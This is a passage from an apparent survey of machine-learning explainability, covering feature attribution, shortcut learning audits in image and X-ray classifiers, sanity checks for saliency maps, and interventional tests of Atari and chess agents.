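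Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act at random, provided δ is below ½, and to environments that the agent observes only in part. He also shows that the agent need only handle goals with two alternative sequences, a much smaller set than the original theorem requires.

A method can satisfy implementation invariance and still recover facts about the environment. The procedure of Richens and colleagues does this using only the policy's outputs, so it too would treat a planner and a lookup table with the same outputs alike. If the table covered enough goals, it would contain the same world model as the planner, spread over its entries. Outputs can therefore carry a great deal of knowledge of the environment. A set of feature scores loses most of it because it summarises one output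 for one goal, while the procedure uses the agent's answers to many different bets.

The theorem does not fully cover the robot in the corridor. Transition probabilities describe how an environment works in general, such as how often a push opens a door, but not what the robot believes about the current situation, such as that this door is locked. The original theorem does not address such beliefs because it assumes the agent sees the whole environment state. The bets also require an agent that accepts a range of goals, and a robot that only delivers parcels may not.

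The theorem recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. To find out what a mistaken agent expects, Richens and colleagues propose assuming instead that the agent has a world model and acts almost optimally according to it. The same procedure then returns the agent's own model, including its errors, but the existence of that model is assumed rather than proved. They add that the theorem does not establish whether an agent uses its world model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows in the philosophical sense.

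### Shapley values for agents

Unlike Richens and colleagues, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) use feature scores. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* identifies three things about an agent that the scores could explain. Behaviour is the probability that the agent's policy gives to an action. Outcomes are the results of acting, measured by the expected return, which is the total reward the agent will collect on average. Predictions are estimates of that return, made by the agent or by an outside observer.

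The example is a self-driving car that navigates by road signs, each with an arrow and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives 10 miles. At the second, it points left and gives 2 miles. The car follows the arrows and ignores the distances. It loses 1 point for each move and earns 10 for arriving. A wrong turn at the second junction takes it off the map and ends the journey.

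To score behaviour, Beechey and colleagues work out what the policy would do if part of the sign were hidden. They average the policy over all the states that fit the visible part, weighted by how often the car is in each. With both parts hidden, the car might be at either junction, so the probability of turning right is ½. At the first junction, seeing either the arrow or the distance is enough to identify the junction, which raises the probability to 1. The arrow and the distance each score 0.25 for turning right there.

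These scores match those of the copied feature, for the same reason. The car never uses the distance, but on this route the distance reveals which way the arrow points. Beechey and colleagues know this and defend the choice as Aas, Jullum and Løland do, because the alternative would run the policy on signs that exist nowhere on the route, such as an arrow to the right with 2 miles. They add that trained networks usually make some use of every feature, so features with no effect are rare. If we assume instead that the car picks a direction at random whenever it cannot see the arrow, the arrow scores 0.5 and the distance scores 0.

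Outcome scores show how much a feature affected the expected result, which behaviour scores do not. At the first junction, left and right lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the expected return is 8 whichever way the car turns. Both features therefore score 0 for the outcome, although the arrow determined the turn. At the second junction, the correct turn earns 9 and the wrong one −1, so turning at random has an expected return of 4. If the car follows only the arrow, the arrow's outcome score is 5, the full difference between 9 and 4.

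Explaining a prediction is different from explaining behavior or an outcome. Hiding the distance does not change how this car drives, so it does not change the outcome. But it could change an observer's prediction of the return, since a car 10 miles away will usually need more moves than one 2 miles away. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier applications of Shapley values to reinforcement learning often confused these targets, and that none of them explained outcomes.

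The framework loses information in the same way as the example of the bank's three rules. Beechey and colleagues also consider a car that can choose correctly from either part of the sign. At the second junction, the arrow and the distance each score 2.5 for the outcome. They would get the same scores if the car needed both parts and turned at random when either was missing. If mud covered half the sign, the first car would still choose correctly, but the second would have to guess.

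An outcome score also describes what will happen to the car, which may differ from what the car predicts. Beechey and colleagues calculate the expected return from the true rules of the environment. If the road beyond the second junction were closed, the return would fall whether or not the car detected the closure. Scores for the car's own predictions reflect what it expects more closely, but each prediction is a single number. An expected return of 4 could mean that the car is certain to arrive after six moves, or that it has an even chance of either arriving on the next move or driving off the map.

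## Audits and controlled tests of classifiers

Feature scores discard most of what a model does, as the bank's three rules showed, but they can still expose a serious fault. Some classifiers give the right answer for a reason that holds only in their training data, and a list of the inputs that mattered can reveal this quickly.

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no dependable connection with the task. A model that relies on one usually passes a test drawn from the same data and fails when the cue disappears. Researchers name this problem after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed able to count and to understand spoken questions around 1900. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans had learned to read his questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see a face.

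### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a faulty classifier to test whether people would notice the fault with LIME's help. They trained a logistic regression on features that a pretrained image network extracted from 20 photographs, in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

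The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it distinguished the animals. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the image patches that had contributed to each answer, and answered the same questions again.

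Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so part of the change may have come from the second look. The case was also easy, because nearly half the students had already got the right idea from two revealing mistakes in ten predictions, and because snow fills large patches of a picture, which are the units that LIME scores.

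A second experiment involved a fault that nobody had planted. Programmers often use 20 Newsgroups, a collection of internet discussion posts, to train text classifiers, for example to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The posts include headers and authors' names, which identify the group but are unrelated to religion. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the raw posts and another after deleting many of these irrelevant words. The raw version was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% versus 88.6%), but the cleaned version was more accurate on web pages about the two subjects, which they had collected separately (69.0% versus 57.3%).

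Anyone who relied on the usual test would therefore have chosen the worse classifier. Internet workers with no expertise in machine learning mostly chose the better one when they compared explanations of the two side by side. In a further experiment, workers marked words in the explanations that seemed irrelevant, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without them. Three rounds took each chain of workers about eleven minutes and produced classifiers that did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. This is stronger evidence of practical value than the wolf experiment, because the explanations helped people repair a real fault as well as notice it.

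### A tag on the horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, audited two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches, and the other was a deep neural network. Both did very well on the test photographs, including those of horses.

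To explain individual answers, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the output and works backwards through the model. At each step it divides a unit's share of the output among the units that fed into it, roughly according to how much each contributed, until it has spread the whole output over the pixels. If R_p is the score of pixel p, then

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

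For some photographs of horses, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small line of text that gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that class. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the photographs were collected automatically from Flickr, where pictures of horses very often carried a copyright watermark. Neither the organisers of the PASCAL VOC competition nor its participants noticed the tags for many years.

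Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier's output for "horse" dropped sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". They had used the heatmap to choose what to edit, but the results show that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag whether or not the heatmap can be trusted.

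Reading heatmaps one by one takes an expert a long time, so the researchers also wrote a program that sorts all the heatmaps for a class into groups of similar ones. It found four groups for "horse". One group's heatmaps marked a horse and rider, and another's marked hurdles and other surroundings of a riding event. The other two groups marked the source tag, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images.

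The program also found a fault in the neural network, which had looked sound compared with its rival. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads the edges of other pictures. Around aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this, although the scores contained the evidence.

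### Marks of the hospital on X-rays

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups published neural networks that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that in many of the training sets the positive images came from one source and the negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the lettering on the films, would then predict the label perfectly. The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

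DeGrave's team had to rebuild the networks before auditing them. DeGrave told Physics World that researchers usually publish directions for making a model instead of the trained model, and that the same directions can produce a range of models (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*). The team therefore made and audited hundreds of variants.

They modeled their first dataset on the published ones, combining 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital with 408 X-rays, most of them positive, taken largely from figures in scientific articles. Their second dataset was meant to be fairer, with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain.

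DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive image than to a randomly chosen negative one. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. They report that networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources but 0.76 on images from the Spanish hospitals, losing about half of their advantage over guessing. Networks trained on the Spanish data fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on images from the first dataset's sources, so collecting images from one region had not solved the problem.

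A drop of this size can occur even when a classifier relies on real signs of disease. The images from scientific articles might show unusually clear signs, while the Spanish hospitals labelled patients by laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. The drop persisted, as it did when they used simpler models.

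They drew saliency maps to see what the networks were using. Their method was Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages the scores over many baselines, in this case X-rays of patients without COVID-19. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also often marked the diaphragm, arrows, the edges of the image and the small letters that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

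Critics had complained that medical saliency maps often miss the diseased area. DeGrave and colleagues suspected that the maps were accurate and that the networks were not using signs of the disease. In each of 100 images, they replaced the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with pixels from an average positive image. This changed the output more than replacing the same number of random pixels did, so the highlighted pixels did influence the network's output.

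They then swapped the side letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86, a chance of about one in a million, to −0.01, or about even odds. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised the output more. The positive image's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a predicted chance of nearly 99%. The letters had a large effect, but the network also relied on other features. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

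In a third method, DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and positive ones as negative. The network altered the letters and borders, but it also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. The classifiers usually assigned the redrawn images to the opposite class. The data therefore contained real signs of disease, and the classifiers may have made some use of them.

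The audit also found that testing a model at another hospital, the obvious alternative to explanations, can miss shortcuts that work in both places. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from either dataset. If men test positive more often than women, a model could use sex to score well at a new hospital without finding any disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They inferred this from the size of the drop in performance and the existence of shared shortcuts, and did not measure the share directly.

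Later work supports the general warning. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically usable models a year into the COVID-19 pandemic, and notes that it also occurs with other diseases and network designs.

### Tests with a known answer

Audits become well known when someone finds a fault, and nobody can count the faults that heatmaps did not reveal. Researchers can avoid this bias by testing explanations on models whose workings they already know.

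Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on reviews of books and DVDs. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words LIME should find. LIME found more than 90% of the words the models used. A method that removed words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because deleting a single word often left the answer unchanged, as it does with an "or" rule when either of two words is enough.

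Neural networks have no such answer key, but a researcher can damage one and see whether its explanations change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced two such checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer. The other trains a network on shuffled labels, so that it has no real relation between picture and label to learn. A saliency map that describes what a network has learned should look different after either change. Plain gradients passed, but guided backpropagation, a popular variant that produces crisp outlines of objects, gave almost the same picture for a trained network and a randomised one. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a photograph without a trained model.

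The checks showed that a convincing heatmap can carry almost no information about the network. Passing the checks is only weak evidence that a method explains the network, because a method that turned the parameters into meaningless noise would also pass.

Planting shortcuts tests more directly what auditors want to know. In a simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to reviews. Each word was twice as common in one class of training reviews as in the other, but equally common in both classes of test reviews. They then trained pairs of classifiers that looked equally accurate during development but differed by at least five percentage points on the test reviews. A simulated user that distrusted every artificial word in an explanation picked the better classifier more reliably with LIME than with the alternatives, though it already knew which words were artificial.

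In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations would reveal a network's reliance on a spurious cue to someone who did not know what to look for. They added artificial marks to real images and trained networks that demonstrably relied on them. The methods they tested, including feature attribution, were ineffective at revealing this reliance, especially when the cue had no visible shape of its own, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also indicated reliance on a cue that the network did not use.

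The history of the audits is consistent with this. DeGrave and colleagues already had reason to suspect differences between hospitals, and a line of text in the corner of a horse picture is obviously out of place. People missed the blue padding, which looked like sky.

Some cues in chest X-rays cover the whole image, like the sepia tone that LIME could not express. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* presents a way to search for such cues without heatmaps. It uses small "detective" networks, each trained to respond to one property such as sharpness, and tests whether a detective can separate the positive from the negative X-rays in a dataset. In COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, sharpness and contrast both predicted the label. Neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method can only detect properties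 that someone has thought to test, but it gives a clear answer for those.

### Preferences built into the methods

More recently, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, also used random labels, but with text. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, the words and punctuation marks that a language model processes as units. Some sequences mixed "table", "the" and full stops, some consisted only of full stops and commas, and some were shuffled sets of different punctuation marks. They labelled each sequence at random, then trained two language models, BERT and its successor ModernBERT, on these sequences ten times each with different random starting values. As expected, the models could do no better than chance.

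Kamp and colleagues then applied six attribution methods and recorded which token each method ranked highest in every test sequence. Since the labels had no connection with the text, no position or token should have ranked highest more often than any other. They measured the departure from an even distribution on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the greatest possible).

All six methods showed systematic biases. The plain gradient was usually the most affected by position. On the sequences of full stops and commas, it departed from even shares by 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, compared with 0.11 and 0.16 for Integrated Gradients and 0.23 and 0.07 for LIME. For ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token. But the ranking depended on the material. On the shuffled punctuation marks with ModernBERT, the plain gradient had almost no position bias (0.05) but a large bias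 towards particular marks (0.56). ModernBERT, the newer model, tended to produce less position bias than BERT but more bias towards particular tokens.

Some of these preferences may describe the models accurately. A network that learns nothing useful from random labels can still respond slightly more to its first token because of its earlier training or starting values, and a faithful method should show this. Kamp and colleagues answer that different methods gave different preferences for the same trained network, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods. Their procedure also exaggerates the importance of small differences, because it takes the top-ranked token from every sequence even if all 20 scores are close to zero. A user who looked at the sizes of the scores might have realised that there was nothing to explain.

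A second experiment therefore used models that did learn. The task was to recognise texts about causes and effects, and both models were almost always right. Each text had three sentences, and the test set included every text in all six sentence orders. If one sentence contains the decisive phrase, it should get the top score wherever it appears, so each position should have the top score a third of the time. Departures from these even shares were much smaller than in the first experiment. For BERT, the last sentence got the top score slightly more often. For ModernBERT on texts about causes, LIME departed from even shares by 0.01 and a version of SHAP by 0.11.

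In these results, the plain gradient, which had passed the 2018 randomisation checks on images, was often the most biased method on text, so passing one check does not establish that a method is reliable. Kamp and colleagues also found that the method that disagreed most with the others was usually the most biased. This gives users a reason to compute scores with several methods and be suspicious of any that disagrees with the rest. Two standard measures of faithfulness, which compare the model's output with and without the top-ranked tokens, failed to single out the plain gradient.

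### A refused loan

The people who ran the audits so far wanted to find faults. An applicant who has been refused a loan depends on the bank for an explanation, and the bank may prefer that she find no faults. She wants to know which factors counted against her, so that she can correct an error, improve her chances or challenge the decision, and feature scores suit this question well.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that feature scores cannot be relied on in adversarial settings, where the interests of those giving and receiving the explanation conflict. In cooperative settings, such as debugging or scientific research, everyone wants the most informative explanation. But a bank that expects an applicant to use its explanation against it has an incentive to make its decision look impossible to challenge.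 It can do so without lying, because LIME, SHAP and similar methods leave many choices open, and the bank can pick the combination that suits it.

An invented loan model gives two points for every 10,000 euros of income, subtracts three if the applicant lives in a certain district, and grants a loan at four points or more. One applicant earns 30,000 euros and lives in the district, so she gets 6 − 3 = 3 points and the bank refuses her. If she lived anywhere else, she would get six points and the bank would grant the loan.

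The bank can explain the three points by comparing her with someone who earns 40,000 euros. It may choose a person from her own district or from elsewhere:

| Baseline | Points at the baseline | Score for income | Score for district |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 euros, same district | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| 40,000 euros, another district | 8 | −2 | −3 |

Both rows are correct for their baselines, and LIME-style regressions or a different treatment of related features would give the bank more explanations to choose from. If it uses the baseline from her own district, the bank can truthfully report that only her income counted against her. It can also give a matching counterfactual explanation, that she would have had exactly four points with an income of 35,000 euros, without her ever learning that her address decided the outcome.

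An outsider cannot easily catch the bank doing this either. Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and both rows are. An examiner with access to the model could change the applicant's address and watch the decision change, but then she has tested the decision directly and no longer needs the explanation. They conclude that a society unwilling to leave such discretion to the users of opaque models should forbid those models in these settings and require models that people can understand from the start. They wrote while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, and found it unclear whether the draft or existing data protection law required explanations of this kind.

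The objection holds for explanations chosen by the bank, but it is weaker against scores in general. A regulator could fix the method and the baseline in advance, or demand scores for several baselines, which in the example would reveal the second row. This would remove the bank's easiest choices, though the bank would still decide how to define the features.

Direct tests also require a guess about which features matter. Bordt and colleagues themselves note that such models often describe a person by dozens or hundreds of features, and nobody can try every combination of changes. An examiner who computes her own scores can use them to decide which features to change first, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters on the X-rays. Even a partial answer may be useful to the applicant. If the bank's records give her income as 3,000 euros instead of 30,000, a large negative score for income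 will prompt her to check the figure, whatever the bank's motives. She should not use the score to judge how much a higher income would help, because the impossibility theorem shows that scores carry no guarantee on that point.

### From reliance to meaning

Feature scores, combined with experiments that change the input, can establish that a model relies on a particular feature. There is little doubt that the models relied on the tag on the Ferrari and the letters on the X-ray. But these audits did not establish what the models took the tag or the letters to be; human readers supplied that interpretation.

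The students described the feature as snow, but the classifier also labeled pictures with light backgrounds and no snow as "wolf", so it may have detected only pale pixels near the bottom of the picture. LIME would highlight the same patch whether the classifier was detecting snow or pale pixels. Testing it on photographs of huskies on white sand could help settle the question, but somebody would first have to think of that alternative.

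The high scores for the diaphragm on the X-rays are harder to interpret. DeGrave and colleagues took them as a sign that the networks were picking up how patients had been positioned, because radiologists do not normally look there for COVID-19. They tested this interpretation for the shoulders by moving them, but for the diaphragm they relied on medical knowledge. A network that used the diaphragm to judge how far the lungs had expanded could produce the same high scores.

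A successful swap does not show why the letters affect the output. A radiologist who recognised a style of lettering might infer that the film came from the hospital that sends only COVID-19 patients. If she heard that the hospital had begun to send all its patients, she would stop treating the letters as evidence. A network might likewise represent the hospital, or it might only link the shape of a letter to a higher output. Swapping the letters raises the output in both cases, and the saliency map marks the same few pixels.

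## Tests that change the game an agent is playing

In a video game, a researcher can change the world as well as the picture, whereas DeGrave and colleagues could swap the letters on an X-ray but not change the hospital that produced it. The game program keeps a record of where everything is and draws each frame from it, so researchers can edit the record to create a new situation and watch what the agent does. Much of this research uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, because standard learning algorithms can play many of them well from the pixels alone.

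### Saliency maps for agents

The agents in these studies are neural networks that take frames of the game as input. An actor-critic agent has two outputs, a policy (the "actor") and a value function (the "critic"). A deep Q-network (DQN) instead outputs a Q-value for each action. The Q-value Q(s, a) estimates the total reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual. Researchers can compute a saliency map for any of these outputs.

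Jacobian saliency is the gradient method from image classification, applied to an agent's output. It is cheap, but Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found its maps hard to interpret, because a gradient can point towards a change in the pixels that has no physical meaning in the game. They introduced a perturbation method that blurs one small region at a time:

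I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × A

Here I is the frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is largest at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it. Zeiler and Fergus had covered regions with a grey square, but a square adds edges and a colour of its own. A blur only makes the contents of the region less certain, such as the exact position of a ball. The saliency of the region for the policy is

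S = ½ × Σ [πₐ(I) − πₐ(I′)]²

where πₐ is the network's raw score for action a, before the network converts its scores into probabilities, and the sum runs over all actions. For the critic, S is half the squared change in the value estimate. Because of the squaring, the map shows how strongly a region affected the output, but not whether it made the chosen action more or less likely.

Object-based saliency, from Iyer and colleagues, tests whole objects. A program finds each object by comparing the frame with stored pictures, paints over it in the background colour, and subtracts the chosen action's new Q-value from its original one.

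### What the Atari maps seemed to show

Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent for Pong, a simple version of table tennis, that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the ball approached, the saliency maps highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. They concluded instead that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked only because the opponent was fully predictable.

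This may be right, but the maps are weak evidence for it. The method blurs only the current frame, but these agents had memory. If the network had already stored the ball's path from earlier frames, blurring the ball might change little. Changing the opponent's behaviour would have tested the conclusion directly.

In Space Invaders, the actor's map marked one alien shortly before the agent shot at it, which suggested the agent picked out individual targets. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and strong players open a tunnel so the ball can bounce behind it. The critic's map was almost blank until the far left of the wall lit up, and that region then stayed salient for about 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues took this as the start of a "tunneling mode".

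The maps also helped find faults. One Ms. Pac-Man agent that played poorly ran into ghosts, and its maps marked the corridors it had cleared but not the ghosts, so Greydanus and colleagues checked the rewards and found that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it.

To check the method, they added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame to encode the move an expert agent would make. They trained some agents with these hints and others with random values in the same place. The two groups played indistinguishably, but their saliency maps differed clearly, and the maps helped students judge which agent had the more robust strategy. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026), which offers a fully known Atari machine as a standard for testing explanations, points out that they verified the maps only in this case, where they had inserted the decisive feature themselves. The experiment confirms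 that the method can detect reliance on a known cue, but the claims about aiming and tunnelling go further because they concern what the agent was trying to do.

### Forty-six claims and three experiments

To examine how researchers use such maps, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers that cited the inventors of four kinds: the three described above and maps taken from attention mechanisms, which are parts of a network that weight some regions of the input more than others. Eleven of the papers used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total.

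All 46 claims treated the salient areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 of them also offered an explanation of the behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. In the first case, Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside the route. The agent left it uneaten. In the second, they turned a formation of spaceships in Space Invaders upside down, but the agent kept shooting from its usual place and failed to clear the ships. In the third, Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a submarine agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They watched several more games and found that most of its deaths were from suffocation.

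Many of the unchecked claims were about how an agent understood its situation. One was that an agent in a racing game recognised dawn from the colours of the sky and mountains and prepared for the next race. Another was that an agent noticed a diver but mistook him for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear how anyone could disprove the second claim. A researcher might compare the network's internal activity for divers and for enemies, but the saliency map shows only that the diver's pixels affected the output.

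They recommend that such claims state which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned to represent, and what behaviour results. For Breakout, the claim becomes that the bricks are salient, that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. A researcher can then change the bricks and see whether the rest of the claim still holds.

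### Blurring pixels and changing the game state

A saliency method alters the frame after the game has drawn it. If we blur the ball in Breakout, the game's stored position for the ball stays the same, and the ball continues on its path. The game could also never draw the blurred frame. The network did not see such frames in training, so we may learn little about how it plays from its response to them. Aas, Jullum and Løland raised the same objection to Shapley values computed from impossible combinations of features.

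If we change the ball's stored position instead, the game draws an ordinary frame with the ball in its new place, and the agent has to deal with the new situation. Atrey and colleagues did this with Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can set every part of the game state.

They call a change to the pixels alone a distortion. To test a claim about tunnels, they wanted changes that altered the game state but kept the tunnel, such as mirroring the wall. Some changes alter too many things at once. For example, moving the player to the other side of the board changes its distance from every enemy and every reward, so nobody can tell which of these made the difference. Researchers who study causation call this a "fat-hand" intervention, after a hand too big to press one key at a time.

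### Bricks, scores and enemies

Atrey and colleagues trained actor-critic agents to play Breakout and Amidar, and computed Jacobian, perturbation and object-based saliency maps for both. They chose their hypotheses by watching videos of the maps and noting what stood out.

For Breakout, they tested the claim that the agent aims at tunnels. If the network has learned to recognise a tunnel, the tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. But when they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel lost saliency in one direction and gained it in the other. Since the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks, but the saliency pattern still did not persist.

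When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the ball, paddle and bricks together, the saliency around the tunnel changed, even though the situation was the same with left and right exchanged. The network's response evidently depended on where the tunnel was on the screen. Moving only the bricks cannot establish this, because an agent that recognises tunnels everywhere could still respond less to one that is hard to reach from where the paddle is. The mirroring test did not measure where the agent sent the ball, so it does not show whether the agent aimed at tunnels in some places and not in others.

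In Amidar, as in Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The score on the screen was often as salient as the player's figure. The agent might have learned that a rising score means reward. The game always unfolds in the same way, so the agent might instead have been using the score to look up its next move, much as a driver might turn left when the odometer reaches a certain number.

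Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to 0 every few steps, replaced it with random numbers every few steps, kept it fixed throughout the game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. The agent earned less reward in every case, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. For object-based maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

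The text of *Exploratory Not Explanatory* describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but its appendix gives very small p-values for three of the four. Those p-values are not good evidence for the saliency maps, because with about a thousand time steps even a weak correlation can be significant. A correlation of 0.274 means that the change in saliency accounts for less than 8% of the variation in the change in reward.

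The saliency maps correctly showed that the agent relied on the displayed score, since changing the score made it play worse. They did not show how the agent used the score. The digits were about as salient when the agent played badly as when it played well, so a researcher who looked only at the maps would not have known that a fixed score or a countdown would harm its play.

The third test concerned enemies in Amidar, which looked more salient when they were close to the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues recorded the distance and saliency of all five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies nearer or further away. For object-based maps, the correlations between distance and saliency after the moves were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant.

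The results for perturbation maps are less clear than the main text suggests. In ordinary play, the appendix reports correlations between distance and salience of −0.19 to −0.32, so closer enemies tended to be somewhat more salient. But when the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation was −0.13 for one enemy and statistically insignificant for the other four. The weak pattern in ordinary play may have come from something else that changed along with distance, such as where on the board the agent met its enemies.

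This refutes the observers' impression but does not show that the agent was unaware of its enemies. An enemy two squares away but retreating may matter less than one ten squares away in the only open passage. The human observers judged an enemy's importance by its distance, and the network may have used a different criterion.

The study is limited to two games and one type of agent, a network without memory trained at default settings. Atrey and colleagues describe their choice of model as arbitrary, and they meant to demonstrate a method of testing. They warn that repeated interventions would work badly on agents with memory, which carry traces of the earlier situation into the new one. We can't infer from three failed hypotheses how many of the other claims in the literature are false, but they do show that plausible interpretations of saliency maps can fail when tested. Almost nobody had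 tested them, so the recommendation to use the maps for exploring and not for explaining seems fair.

### More specific maps

One reply is that the saliency maps were poor because they were computed with poor formulas. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, illustrate this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop and traps Black's rook and queen. The move works because a knight protects the bishop. White's queen plays no part in it, but removing the queen makes White's position worse whatever White plays, so the older methods mark it as salient. They also mark a black pawn whose removal would make a different bishop move attractive.

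Puri and colleagues wanted a map that ignores both pieces. Their method, SARFA, first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

where b runs over all the legal moves. Removing a piece changes the share of the chosen move by Δp, the share before minus the share after. If a piece raises the value of every move equally, as White's queen roughly does, Δp is close to 0. To detect pieces like the pawn, they compare the shares of the other moves among themselves before and after the removal. The difference D is 0 if nothing has changed and grows without limit. The final score is

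S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), with K = 1 / (1 + D)

This is the harmonic mean, an average that is low whenever either K or Δp is low. Suppose removing a piece lowers the share of the chosen move by 0.6. If the other moves keep their relative shares, D is 0, K is 1 and the piece scores 0.75. If those relative shares change enough that D is 4, K is 0.2 and the piece scores 0.3.

Forty chess players tried to solve 15 puzzles, with or without maps. They solved 72% of the puzzles with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map, and 41% with maps from the blur method's formula, which often marked pieces unrelated to the solution. The reported figure for object-based maps is 25%, but the text of *Explain Your Move* calls these maps marginally better than none, so one of the two must be wrong. SARFA's maps also best matched the pieces that three experts had marked as important in 100 puzzles.

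The new formula improves the map by removing irrelevant pieces. But a map that marks the bishop, knight, rook and queen does not show what the trap is. A strong player can work it out from the marked pieces because she knows chess, and the line she finds may differ from the one Stockfish calculated. Agreement with experts shows that the map fits human reasoning about the position, but the program may have arrived at the move differently.

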